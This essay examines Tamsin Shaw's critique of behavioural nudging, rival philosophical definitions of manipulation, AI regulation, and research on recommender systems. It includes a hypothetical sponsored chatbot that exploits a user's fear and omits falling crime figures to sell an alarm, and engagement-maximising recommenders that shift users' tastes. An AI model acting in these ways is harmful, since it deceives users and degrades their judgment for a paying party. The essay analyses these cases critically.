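# Tamsin Shaw's critique of behavioural manipulation and the debate over manipulative AI

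## What Shaw argued, and what she has written about AI

Tamsin Shaw is a philosopher at New York University. Her biography at the university's Center for Ballet and the Arts lists a book on Nietzsche's political scepticism and later work on Max Weber and Richard Wagner. In essays for general readers between 2016 and 2018, she argued that governments and technology companies were using behavioural science to change what people do without giving them reasons, and that this threatened democracy. The essays came out before conversational AI was widely used, but they raise the question of when influence becomes manipulation, which people now ask about AI systems.

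Manipulation here means influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. They usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence they can assess. Nonrational influence works in any other way.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any option. An employer nudges new staff to save by enrolling them in a pension plan that they are free to leave. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a policy on nudges, called libertarian paternalism. It steers people toward what they would judge better for themselves while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Much of the psychology behind it comes from Daniel Kahneman, who divided thought into the fast, automatic System One and the slow, deliberate System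 Two. Priming uses a cue, often one that people do not notice, to affect their later mood or behaviour. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what each user sees, usually by predicting what they will click, watch or buy. A language model is an AI system that learns from text and can hold a conversation and produce arguments.

### The argument of "The Invisible Manipulators of Your Mind"

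Shaw made her fullest case in "The Invisible Manipulators of Your Mind", which The New York Review of Books published in April 2017. It was nominally a review of *The Undoing Project*, Michael Lewis's book about Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky. The two psychologists had found that people make predictable errors when they face uncertain choices. For instance, they overrate dangers that happen to be on their minds, and they leave things as they are even when a change would help them. A well-meaning official can therefore plan around these errors, with a vivid reminder of a likely danger or with automatic enrolment in a pension. Lewis told this as a happy story, but Shaw objected that anyone who can predict an error can also exploit it, and that many people had noticed this. One CIA analyst had called Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* a "must read" for intelligence officers.

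Shaw's argument starts from how the techniques work, which she says is through "our emotional triggers and unconscious biases" rather than information and argument. She illustrates this with an example from Alexander Nix, then chief executive of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Nix asked an audience to imagine a landowner who wants strangers off a private beach. A sign could mark where the public beach ends, but Nix said a sign warning of a shark would work better because it appeals to a stronger motive. The example does not clearly show the fault Shaw is criticising. The obvious problem with the sign is that it is a lie, and a swimmer who believes it and stays away is reasoning perfectly well from a false premise. Shaw does remark that Cambridge Analytica was less scrupulous about lies than behavioural economists are. But deception and nonrational influence are different faults,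 and a pension default can influence people nonrationally without deceiving them.

She then turns to Thaler and Sunstein's defence that a nudge leaves people "better off, as judged by themselves", and that it neither coerces nor manipulates them because it removes no options. Shaw replies that behavioural scientists now claim to be able to shape people's "fundamental preferences, values, and desires". If a technique has changed what someone wants, their satisfaction afterwards is partly a result of the technique, so their satisfaction cannot justify using it.

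To show that the concern is practical, Shaw points to research on happiness. Kahneman holds that people are poor judges of their own well-being. Psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania's World Well-Being Project set out to measure it more objectively, partly with data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that had gathered six million personality-test results. Shaw treats two worries as one. An expert might overrule a person's own view of what is good for them, or might change that view. Only changing the view makes "as judged by themselves" an unreliable standard, since an expert who overrules people is no longer applying it. An ordinary pension default does neither, because the saver can look at a payslip and decide much as they would have before. Her objection is therefore strong against preference shaping (influence that changes what a person wants) but weak against nudges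 in general.

Shaw questions whether people remain free to choose otherwise when someone is trying to influence their behaviour. In 2008 Thaler and Kahneman both spoke at a meeting of Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. Thaler described choices that a user can reverse with one click. Kahneman described priming, including smiley faces that flash on a screen too quickly for anyone to detect. Shaw compares the two talks. A user can undo a default with one click only if they know there is something to undo, and when people cannot perceive the cue, their freedom to resist looks "more theoretical than real". She makes the same complaint about Facebook's experiment on the moods of about 700,000 users who did not know about it. This part of her argument is mainly an objection to concealment, so it would not rule out a default that an employer explains at the top of the enrolment letter.

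Shaw denies that System One and System Two are separate. She draws on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who asked in 1981 whether experiments could demonstrate human irrationality. Kahneman identifies intuitions by how they feel, as quick and effortless judgments, while philosophers like Cohen use the word for judgments that cannot be justified any further. For example, nobody can argue for the principle of non-contradiction without relying on it. People accept it because they find it self-evident, and all their careful deliberation rests on it. Slow reasoning therefore depends on intuition, and no one can judge an influence bad just because it reaches System One, or good just because it reaches System Two.

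Shaw proposes asking instead "what can and cannot be rationally justified". She concludes that change imposed by others through nonrational means is more coercive than change that results from people evaluating justifications, and that such imposed change also erodes people's capacity to think critically about their society.

That test could require only that a policy be justifiable, or it could require that people actually weigh the reasons for it. Automatic enrolment passes the first version, since an employer could justify it to any worker who asked, but fails the second, since it works because people leave forms alone. Shaw's wording favours the second, stricter reading, on which most nudges fail, including well-meant ones. She also uses "coercive" well beyond its usual sense, in which someone makes a threat or takes an option away. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025), who is on the other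 side of the argument, has since taken up the idea that the wrong might need a different name and a tighter definition.

### Doubts about the science

Shaw also argues at length in the same essay that the science is shaky. When someone gives a wrong answer about what is "likely", the psychologist has to be sure that the person is using the word as probability theory does, and isn't answering from a belief in luck, fate or God. Priming is even harder to establish, because when a reminder of death seems to make people more cautious, psychologists must rule out many other causes before they can attribute the effect to System One. Shaw cites the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and two colleagues, who had used published statistics, rather than repeat experiments, to predict how well the studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* would replicate. They gave the chapter on priming an F and the chapters they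 had assessed by then a C-minus overall, although Kahneman and Tversky's own work did well. Kahneman took the predictions seriously and regretted having cited studies with such small samples.

She is just as wary of Cambridge Analytica, which had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Nix claimed to hold personality profiles of every adult in America, and four or five thousand pieces of data on each potential voter. Shaw noticed that he went from citing hundreds of thousands of completed questionnaires to claiming profiles of the whole adult population. Either this was "an empty boast", she wrote, or there was a disturbing story about how the firm got the data. She reminded readers that they were watching a sales pitch. She also cited Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who had worked with the firm's parent company, SCL Group. Kogan thought the profiles were too inaccurate to be useful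 for any individual, though the errors cancelled out in an average for, say, California. Nobody could test whether the firm had changed any votes, because an election has no control group.

All this leaves an awkward question. If priming does not replicate, and psychological targeting is largely salesmanship, what is there to fear?

Shaw's best answer is that the techniques do not depend on the theory. Governments, religions and artists have used many of them for centuries on intuition alone, but she says organisations now test them extensively and combine them with data analysis. This seems right, because a company can show two versions of a page to a million visitors and learn which one works without relying on any theory about System One. But her answer means that the danger depends on the techniques' measured effects, and she had few measurements to offer.

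Shaw has another answer, which is that the two-systems picture makes the techniques respectable even if they fail. Once people accept that individuals reason badly in predictable ways, experts and algorithms can be presented as reason itself, or as "System Two, implemented from above". She adds that democracy is at risk as soon as campaigns rely less on information that voters can scrutinise, whatever Cambridge Analytica achieved. That is plausible as a point about effort, since money a campaign spends on personality profiles is not spent on explaining its policies. She also claims that nonrational influence wears down people's capacity for critical reflection, but the essay contains no evidence for this psychological change over time.

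In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. But studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which inflates the average of published results. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted the same data for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. They acknowledged that some nudges might still work, since the results varied widely.

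To account for unpublished studies, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two large nudge units in the United States for *RCTs to Scale* (2022). The records covered 126 trials, published or not, and 23 million people. In a sample of trials from academic journals, nudges had raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. They attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse.

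An effect of that size is far from controlling anyone's mind, and Shaw herself wrote that psychologists had not found "the secret key to mind control". It is still not negligible for an institution that reaches a whole population, because 1.4 percentage points across ten million people is 140,000 people. The trials hardly test her deeper worry, because they recorded whether people did a particular thing, not whether their values had changed. A typical nudge of this kind is also one message sent to everybody, and it uses none of the personal data that alarmed her about Cambridge Analytica.

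In 2017 Shaw presented the story of Cambridge Analytica as either an empty boast or a disturbing one, and both turned out to be true. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported to Parliament in October 2020 after a long investigation. The Commissioner found that the company had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available software, that its claims about how much data it held on Americans looked exaggerated, and that some people inside the company had doubted the reliability of its work. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, had told journalists in 2018 that Kogan's personality-test app also collected data on the friends of everyone who took the test, without the friends' consent.

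### Companies, the state and remedies

The following year, again in The New York Review of Books, Shaw (2018) turned from the techniques to the companies that owned them. *Beware the Big Five* is about Microsoft, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Google. She says these companies have "the most sophisticated tools of persuasion humans have ever devised" and immense stores of personal data, and answer to almost nobody. The American government helped to bring this about. Its security agencies supplied nearly all the money for a programme that put $2.5 billion a year into young technology firms, and the CIA's venture capital fund backed the start-up whose product became Google Earth. The government left the patents and the profits with the companies. The founders of Facebook and Google held more than half the votes on their boards, so the public was relying on "the goodwill of a handful of billionaires"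 to keep its information trustworthy.

Her evidence of harm comes mainly from the 2016 election. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw advertisements that Russians had bought to help Trump, and that a further 126 million people were exposed to free posts from Russian-backed groups. These figures show how easily a foreign government could put material in front of voters, but not whether the material changed any votes. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on showing that it did. If a few people decide what most citizens see, and nobody can remove them, that is a reason to want a check on them even before anyone has measured the damage.

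In another piece for the same magazine, *The New Military-Industrial Complex of Big Data Psy-Ops* (2018), Shaw traced the techniques to research on happiness. Kogan had published on kindness and love. Michal Kosinski, who helped to devise the app that inferred personality from Facebook "likes", worked with the Pennsylvania well-being researchers, and several of his papers list funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Shaw sees a pattern that goes back to the cold war, when the military and the CIA paid for much of the classic research on conformity and obedience. She concedes that military money has done good in other fields, such as the medical advances that came from research on biological weapons. But she thinks psychology is different, because a science that aims at technologies of influence is "bound to view us narrowly as manipulable subjects rather than rational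 agents".

"Bound to" is too strong. A researcher can study confirmation bias to teach people to resist it, and Shaw herself had written a year earlier that behavioural science might still help with public education that strengthens critical faculties. Her claim is more convincing about money and incentives, because far more organisations will pay to exploit a bias than to cure one.

Psychologists had already objected to an earlier version of this suspicion. In "The Psychologists Take Power", from February 2016, Shaw began with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped that "technologies of behavior" would solve humanity's problems and whose claims attracted CIA funding. Jonathan Haidt and Steven Pinker, two prominent psychologists whose work she had criticised, wrote to the magazine to defend moral psychology. Shaw replied that the field was invaluable where it sheds light on people's moral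 capacities and limits, but that its claims needed scrutiny because it had risen to prominence during "an extraordinary moral crisis" in the profession. (Some psychologists had been involved in the CIA's torture programme.) That timing is a weak reason to suspect a whole field, and it does not affect whether a given finding is true. It is a better reason to ask who wants the research and what for, as Shaw went on to do.

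Shaw proposes remedies in the last two paragraphs of her essay on psy-ops. She writes that social media companies should, "at a minimum", protect personal data much better, and that the public might over time become less tolerant of platforms whose business depends on collecting and exploiting it. She argues that politicians should stop perfecting technologies that give them access to voters' personal information, and instead inform voters about their policies and make themselves accountable. Academics, in her view, should refuse to apply the outlook of propaganda research to social problems in general, and everyone should watch more closely when private companies bring military techniques into civilian life.

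These measures restrict what a persuader knows, how a platform earns money and who can hold a politician to account. They don't draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Strong data protection would have obstructed Kogan's app, but it would not have affected the shark sign, which frightens visitors without using any data about them.

### AI in Shaw's essays

Shaw says little about AI in this work. In 2017 she quoted a letter to shareholders in which Jeff Bezos described Amazon's "automated machine-learned 'nudges'", more than 70 million in a typical week. She took the nudges to be steering Amazon's customers, but Bezos was describing Selling Coach, a programme that advises merchants who sell on the site. She also repeated a report in *Forbes* that Trump's team had used machine learning. In *Beware the Big Five*, she mentions AI twice, once as Silicon Valley's "new frontier"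 and once in a list of technologies that DARPA says it sponsored. She does not discuss AI as a persuader in either place.

After 2018 she wrote more about oligarchs, executive power and spies. *The Oligarch Threat* (Shaw, 2019) opened with Boris Johnson's arrival as prime minister and Robert Mueller's testimony on Russian interference. A few months later, in *William Barr*, Shaw (2020) compared the American attorney general with Carl Schmitt, the Nazi legal theorist. She does discuss AI in a Byline Times article, *Putin, Bannon & Silicon Valley* (Shaw, 2019). There she complains that Google develops AI in China when it is profitable, and worries that the Chinese military could use the products. She has also been a guest author at Just Security, a website on law and national security.

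Shaw's longest passage on AI is in *Ethical Espionage* (Shaw, 2024), a review of two books about spying published in The New York Review of Books. She spends a paragraph on how intelligence agencies use machine learning to recognise faces, process language and make predictions from openly available data. Her main example, however, shows why human judgment still matters. Three months before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an Israeli analyst warned her superiors that a Hamas training exercise closely matched a known attack plan, and a colonel brushed her off. Shaw concludes that AI "hasn't yet replaced human judgment". This is advice to officials about weighing what they know, and has little to do with machines persuading citizens. The review also complicates her earlier view of manipulation. She reports the philosopher Cécile Fabre's conclusion that spies may justifiably manipulate people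 when this is a necessary, effective and proportionate way to prevent violations of fundamental rights. Shaw adds that such measures must also be prudent, but does not reject the conclusion.

None of these essays contains a sustained argument about AI persuasion, though she has published enough since 2018 that she may well have commented on it elsewhere. Her influence on philosophers who write about manipulation by technology is also hard to see. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum discussed closely related questions in a 2019 article for *Internet Policy Review* and did not cite her. Applying her test to a language model extends it to a case she did not consider in these essays.

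## How other accounts define manipulation

Shaw's test is whether people reach a decision by weighing reasons. The philosopher Robert Noggle has sorted definitions of manipulation into three families: nonrational influence, pressure that falls short of coercion, and trickery. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum summarise them in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). Shaw's view is closest to the first. In other accounts, the fault lies in concealment, the manipulator's attitude or disrespect for the person, and these accounts differ from hers most sharply on nudges.

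### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

Their best argument is that people can allow for an influence only if they notice it. People can usually notice advice, advertising and fashion and adjust for them, as when a customer who knows that a salesman works on commission discounts his enthusiasm. Nobody can discount a hidden influence, which is why people who find out about one later feel "played". The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly.

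Susser and colleagues treat deception as one way of hiding an influence. For example, to get your partner to clean the house, you might falsely say that their mother is coming to visit. This account handles the shark sign better than Shaw's does, because it locates the fault in the lie.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy. To be autonomous, people must be able to think through their choices and act on them, and to endorse their values and goals as their own on reflection. Hidden influence can damage both abilities even when it benefits the person. For example, someone secretly steered into eating better is healthier but can no longer explain his own behaviour to himself. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm.

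On the hidden-influence view, a nudge such as a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is open and helps people think. Putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it relies on a bias and on diners not noticing. A pension default that an employer explains clearly would pass the hidden-influence test, although it fails the stricter version of Shaw's. An open appeal to fear would also trouble Shaw, but it isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence view.

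The account suits digital technology well because companies hold data that reveals people's weak points, their software can adjust what each user sees in real time, and users stop noticing an interface once they are used to it. Susser and colleagues cite internal Facebook documents, which an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017, about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

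### Influence without care for reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that the hidden-influence view is false. In *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021), he borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. He has hidden nothing from her, but most people would call this manipulative. In Klenk's digital example, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the companies do it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

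Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether it occurs depends on how alert the victim is. A car salesman would not have manipulated a buyer who saw through his flattery. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility onto victims, and that governments would respond by educating the public, which is easier than restraining the people who manipulate it.

Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They say that manipulation depends on attempted concealment and succeeds only if the target stays unaware. On this view, the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, which sounds right. Their answer doesn't help with Janice's father, though, unless he was trying to hide something.

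But if manipulation can be open, it is harder to distinguish from coercion. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is unclear what is wrong, and if they go along unwillingly, the case looks like coercion. Klenk addresses this by defining manipulation in terms of the manipulator. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively when they try to get a person to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals to that person any reasons for it. They would have used the method even if it revealed none. The father may believe that Janice has good reasons to stay at home, but he chose to make her feel guilty because it was an effective way to keep her there.

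Klenk and Shaw both contrast manipulation with giving reasons, but Shaw judges it by how the influenced person reached a decision, and Klenk by what the influencer cared about. They disagree about a seller who gives a customer excellent reasons to buy only because giving reasons is an effective way to sell. Shaw has nothing to object to, because the customer weighs the reasons before buying, but the seller is a manipulator under Klenk's definition.

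Klenk's definition covers much ordinary selling, but he doesn't mean it as a condemnation. He counts parents of young children and the designers of many nudges as manipulators, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. He uses the word more neutrally than Shaw, whose critique depends on manipulation being wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, support the neutral usage with an example from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence, without calling security, may deserve applause. But Klenk's definition doesn't determine which careless influences are wrong, so he needs a second theory for that.

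### Sunstein on nudges and AI

Sunstein also prefers to define manipulation before deciding whether it is wrong. He points out that a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect the patient's health, and that this could be right. He doubts that one definition can cover every case. His working definition, given in the book's opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), is influence that fails to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Trickery and hidden influence are common examples, but the definition doesn't require either.

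In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein gives two reasons why manipulation is usually wrong. It insults people's dignity and denies them agency, and it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Shaw could accept nearly all of this, but she and Sunstein disagree about what it takes to respect someone's capacity to deliberate. Shaw's test is stricter because it requires people to actually use that capacity, whereas Sunstein thinks it can be enough that they are able to. On his view, an employer who announces a pension default and makes it easy to opt out has respected all the staff, including those who never think about it.

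His defence of nudges in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) follows from this. He thinks a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely if its goal is legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. He concedes that some nudges "cross the line", and that people can fairly object to a well-intentioned manipulative nudge, certainly if they haven't consented to it. This is a sensible defence of the pension default, which people can read about, vote on and refuse, and it is hard to see what Shaw gains by condemning it. The defence is less convincing against her worry about preference shaping, because public scrutiny protects people only if they can still judge the policy by values it hasn't altered.

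Sunstein thinks the law should start with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money. He calls some manipulators thieves and warns that a general legal right not to be manipulated risks being too vague and too broad.

Sunstein is optimistic about AI because he sees it as a way to fix nudges that treat everyone alike. In *Brave New World?* (2024), he describes research on graphic warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels affected people with self-control problems, whom they were meant to help, less than they affected other people. The average person in a large sample said they would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing the labels. A policy can therefore change behaviour in the intended direction and still leave people worse off overall.

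Sunstein's alternative is a "Choice Engine", which collects some information about a person and recommends what that person should choose. Someone buying a laptop might give a maximum price and weight, and get back a short list. It could also tell a car buyer that a model costing $800 more would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. People often neglect such savings because they undervalue the future. The system might only inform the buyer, or it might put up obstacles such as "are you sure?" questions. Sunstein wants people to remain largely free to choose otherwise, partly because they care about different things.

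Sunstein warns that a Choice Engine might know too little about the person, have biases of its own, or belong to someone who wants the customer's money. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It listed ten techniques, including showing buyers an even more expensive car first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. He wants regulators to adapt consumer protection law to AI, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse than another in every respect. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) repeats both the hope and the warning, and adds that illiberal AI is already "in place".

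*Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, raises a different concern, that the Choice Engine "works". Liberals have traditionally defended free choice by arguing that people know their own interests best. If an AI system knows them better, people can still refuse its advice, but this argument no longer supports their freedom to do so. Shaw made much the same complaint about experts and algorithms presented as reason itself. Sunstein can reply that liberals also value autonomy and dignity for their own sake, but his argument must then rest more on those values than on improved welfare.

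### Definitions for AI developers and regulators

The definition closest to Shaw's comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), most of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google. The paper divides persuasive AI output into two types, both likely to shape or change what users believe, want or do. Rationally persuasive output does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" how the person makes decisions.

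Daniel Susser is one of the co-authors, but this definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden or intentional. Dropping intention makes it easier to apply to software, though whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone is a separate dispute. Like Shaw, El-Sayed and colleagues think the process can be harmful even when the result is good. They are more careful than she is about emotion, which they say can be a proper part of rational thought. They also admit that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

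They argue that conversational AI brings new risks because a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and can shift someone's views over a long relationship in steps too small to notice, and because no human reviews most of what it writes. They criticise existing safeguards for concentrating on harmful outcomes and neglecting harm in the process of influence.

Google DeepMind's own safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), have the same emphasis. They treat harmful manipulation as a risk of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and cover models whose manipulative abilities could cause "large scale harm". When the company added the category in September 2025, it described models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk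 of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

The company tests a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model has reached the critical level for manipulation, the company can release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and supporting that judgment with a written safety case. The April 2026 version introduced lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including biological and chemical weapons, but not for manipulation. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation level "exploratory". The framework is a plan for emergencies, and an AI system could manipulate individual customers every day without coming near the framework's threshold for manipulation.

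Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the ban from a 2023 draft, and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the same main conditions. All of them have to hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially. Because the effect is enough, a company can't escape just by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour.
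- The distortion comes from "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is, or is likely to be, "significant harm" to them or to someone else.

The third condition is the closest to Shaw's account because it concerns a person's ability to judge. The last condition separates the ban from every philosophical account here. Shaw, like Susser and colleagues, thinks the influence itself is wrong or harmful, whatever its consequences. The legislators banned it only where serious harm is likely to follow. That is understandable in a law that has to be enforceable, but it leaves most everyday manipulation to other rules.

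### A chatbot paid by a seller

In a hypothetical case, a woman has told a chatbot over several weeks that she sleeps badly because she is afraid of burglars. When she asks one evening how to make her house safer, it recommends an alarm from a company that pays the chatbot's operator for recommendations. It truthfully tells her that thieves broke into two houses nearby last winter, that the police caught nobody, and that the alarm alerts a guard within a minute. She buys the alarm. The software selected those facts because of her fear, and it left out that burglary in her town has been falling for ten years.

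Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation if she doesn't know about the payment or why she is hearing about those two houses. They condemn a very similar case, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements are shown to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. A small "sponsored" label wouldn't be enough for them, because they think people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. If the chatbot explained all of that, their objection would disappear.

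Klenk's objection would still apply after the explanation, because it depends on how the operator designed the system. If the software picks whatever sells, and true facts about burglary happened to sell, the operator is careless about reasons and the sale is manipulative. If the operator built it to find the real reasons this woman has for buying an alarm, the sale isn't manipulative, even though the company has a financial interest in it. The missing crime figures don't determine whether the sale is manipulative, because Klenk's definition concerns reasons for doing what the influencer wants, and the falling burglary rate is a reason against buying.

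The omission matters much more on Sunstein's view. He says people can deceive with true statements, as when a seller tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, though it will clearly need plenty within six months. If the woman now believes that burglary is getting worse in her town, the chatbot has deceived her. Even if she doesn't, it has probably manipulated her by steering her attention away from what she would want to consider. Personalisation isn't the problem for him, since a Choice Engine could use the same knowledge of her fears to recommend a better lock.

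The chatbot's message fits both of El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions because it gives relevant facts and also exploits the tendency to overrate a danger that is vivid and close to home. They would have to ask whether the message was likely to make her judgment worse, and its omission of the crime figures suggests that it was.

Shaw's test gives the least certain answer, because nobody can tell from the transcript alone how the message worked on the woman. She received information she could assess, and her fear isn't irrational just because it is a feeling. If she weighed the facts and would have changed her mind on learning the crime figures, she was responding to reasons, though to a biased selection of them. But if the message worked by making her too frightened to weigh anything, it was the kind of influence Shaw condemns.

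The EU ban probably wouldn't apply, even if a court found the technique manipulative and accepted that she wouldn't otherwise have bought the alarm. The price of an alarm she can afford is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if the chatbot had sold her a contract she couldn't pay for, or had worsened her anxiety so much that she became ill.

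## Do recommender systems change what people want?

The woman in the alarm example already wanted a safer house, and the chatbot influenced only how she got one. Shaw makes the larger claim that companies change what people want. In The New York Review of Books she wrote that the manipulation of preferences "is now fundamental to the digital economy". Recommender systems are the obvious place to test this claim, because it is clear how one could change a person's tastes without anyone intending it to.

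### How changing tastes can pay

A social media feed usually ranks posts by a score. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula that weights the chance of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10, then deducts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news. A system that considers only the next post does well by correctly predicting what the user will respond to.

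If a company rewards the system for engagement over months, the system can also score well by moving people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. A taste may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for it, or because enthusiasts watch more than people with a mild interest. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to estimate these shifts before a company releases a system, and to penalise them. Other researchers had already noticed the incentive.

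In a hypothetical example, an app shows a woman ten videos a day. She watches cooking lessons for six minutes each and clips about celebrity feuds for four, so a system that chooses each video only for how long she will watch that video shows her cooking and gets 60 minutes a day. Suppose that each week of feud clips makes her watch each clip for a minute longer, up to a limit of ten. A system that shows her only feuds gets 40 minutes a day in the first week and 50 in the second. Its total catches up by the end of the fifth week, and over ten weeks it averages 79 minutes a day, by which time she will say, if asked, that she likes what the app shows her.

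Software can find this strategy through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a reward over time. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind. The software can learn from records showing that people watched more after one sequence of videos than after another, without any theory of why feuds are gripping. The failure of priming research is therefore no reason to worry less about recommender systems.

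Shaw came close to this point in her remarks on testing and data analysis, and she accepted that the effects on society might be "intended or unintended". But she traced those effects to decisions based on "scientific theories of the human mind". She had in mind people who choose a technique, such as a frightening message, and check whether it works. In the mechanism that Carroll and colleagues describe, nobody chooses a technique, and tastes change as a by-product of pursuing a target like viewing time. Shaw's remarks explain how such a system could succeed without good psychology, but she didn't identify the incentive.

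Her example of Amazon's nudges doesn't involve that incentive either, because the merchants who received them presumably wanted to sell more already. But it does show that software can tailor prompts on a scale no human staff could manage. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) compares such tailoring to a cafeteria that is different for every person who walks in.

To test the incentive, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes they could read directly. A system that maximised long-term engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. When the researchers valued the same content by the users' initial tastes, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99, so the long-term system had kept users engaged with content they would originally have found worthless. The short-term system also changed users' tastes, though less.

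The researchers then trained a long-term system that was also rewarded for recommending content that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score on users' original tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 percent, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

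The simulation doesn't show that real recommenders change what people want. The simulated users had tastes that drifted toward whatever was easier to satisfy, and the researchers designed the test so that a long-term system would gain from shifting those tastes. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

Later work has added to the model. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, considered users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some reference system. Choosing that reference is difficult. Random recommendations are a convenient stand-in for having no recommender, but people without one still get suggestions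 from friends, teachers and bookshops, and those suggestions aren't random.

Some changes are welcome. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines. Brown thinks recommendations can prompt people to ask useful questions about themselves, but that people need to know why they are seeing a particular recommendation. A man who sees gay content only because he lives in the Castro, a gay neighbourhood of San Francisco, learns nothing about himself from it.

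### What the experiments found

Facebook's mood experiment is the most notorious test of a feed's influence, and its effect was tiny. For a week in January 2012, researchers at the company and two universities showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in those users' own posts. The results, published in 2014, showed a difference of roughly one word in a thousand. Facebook argued that users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Shaw rightly found this inadequate, but a slight change in people's wording over one week is not a change in what they want.

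Later experiments have measured political feeling. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. After three days with their usual feeds, some participants had those posts moved far down their feeds for a week and others were shown more of them, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

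The study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports results for 1,256 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, while those who saw more finished 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Chenyan Jia, a researcher on the team, told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything" about the reordering, and nearly three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X.

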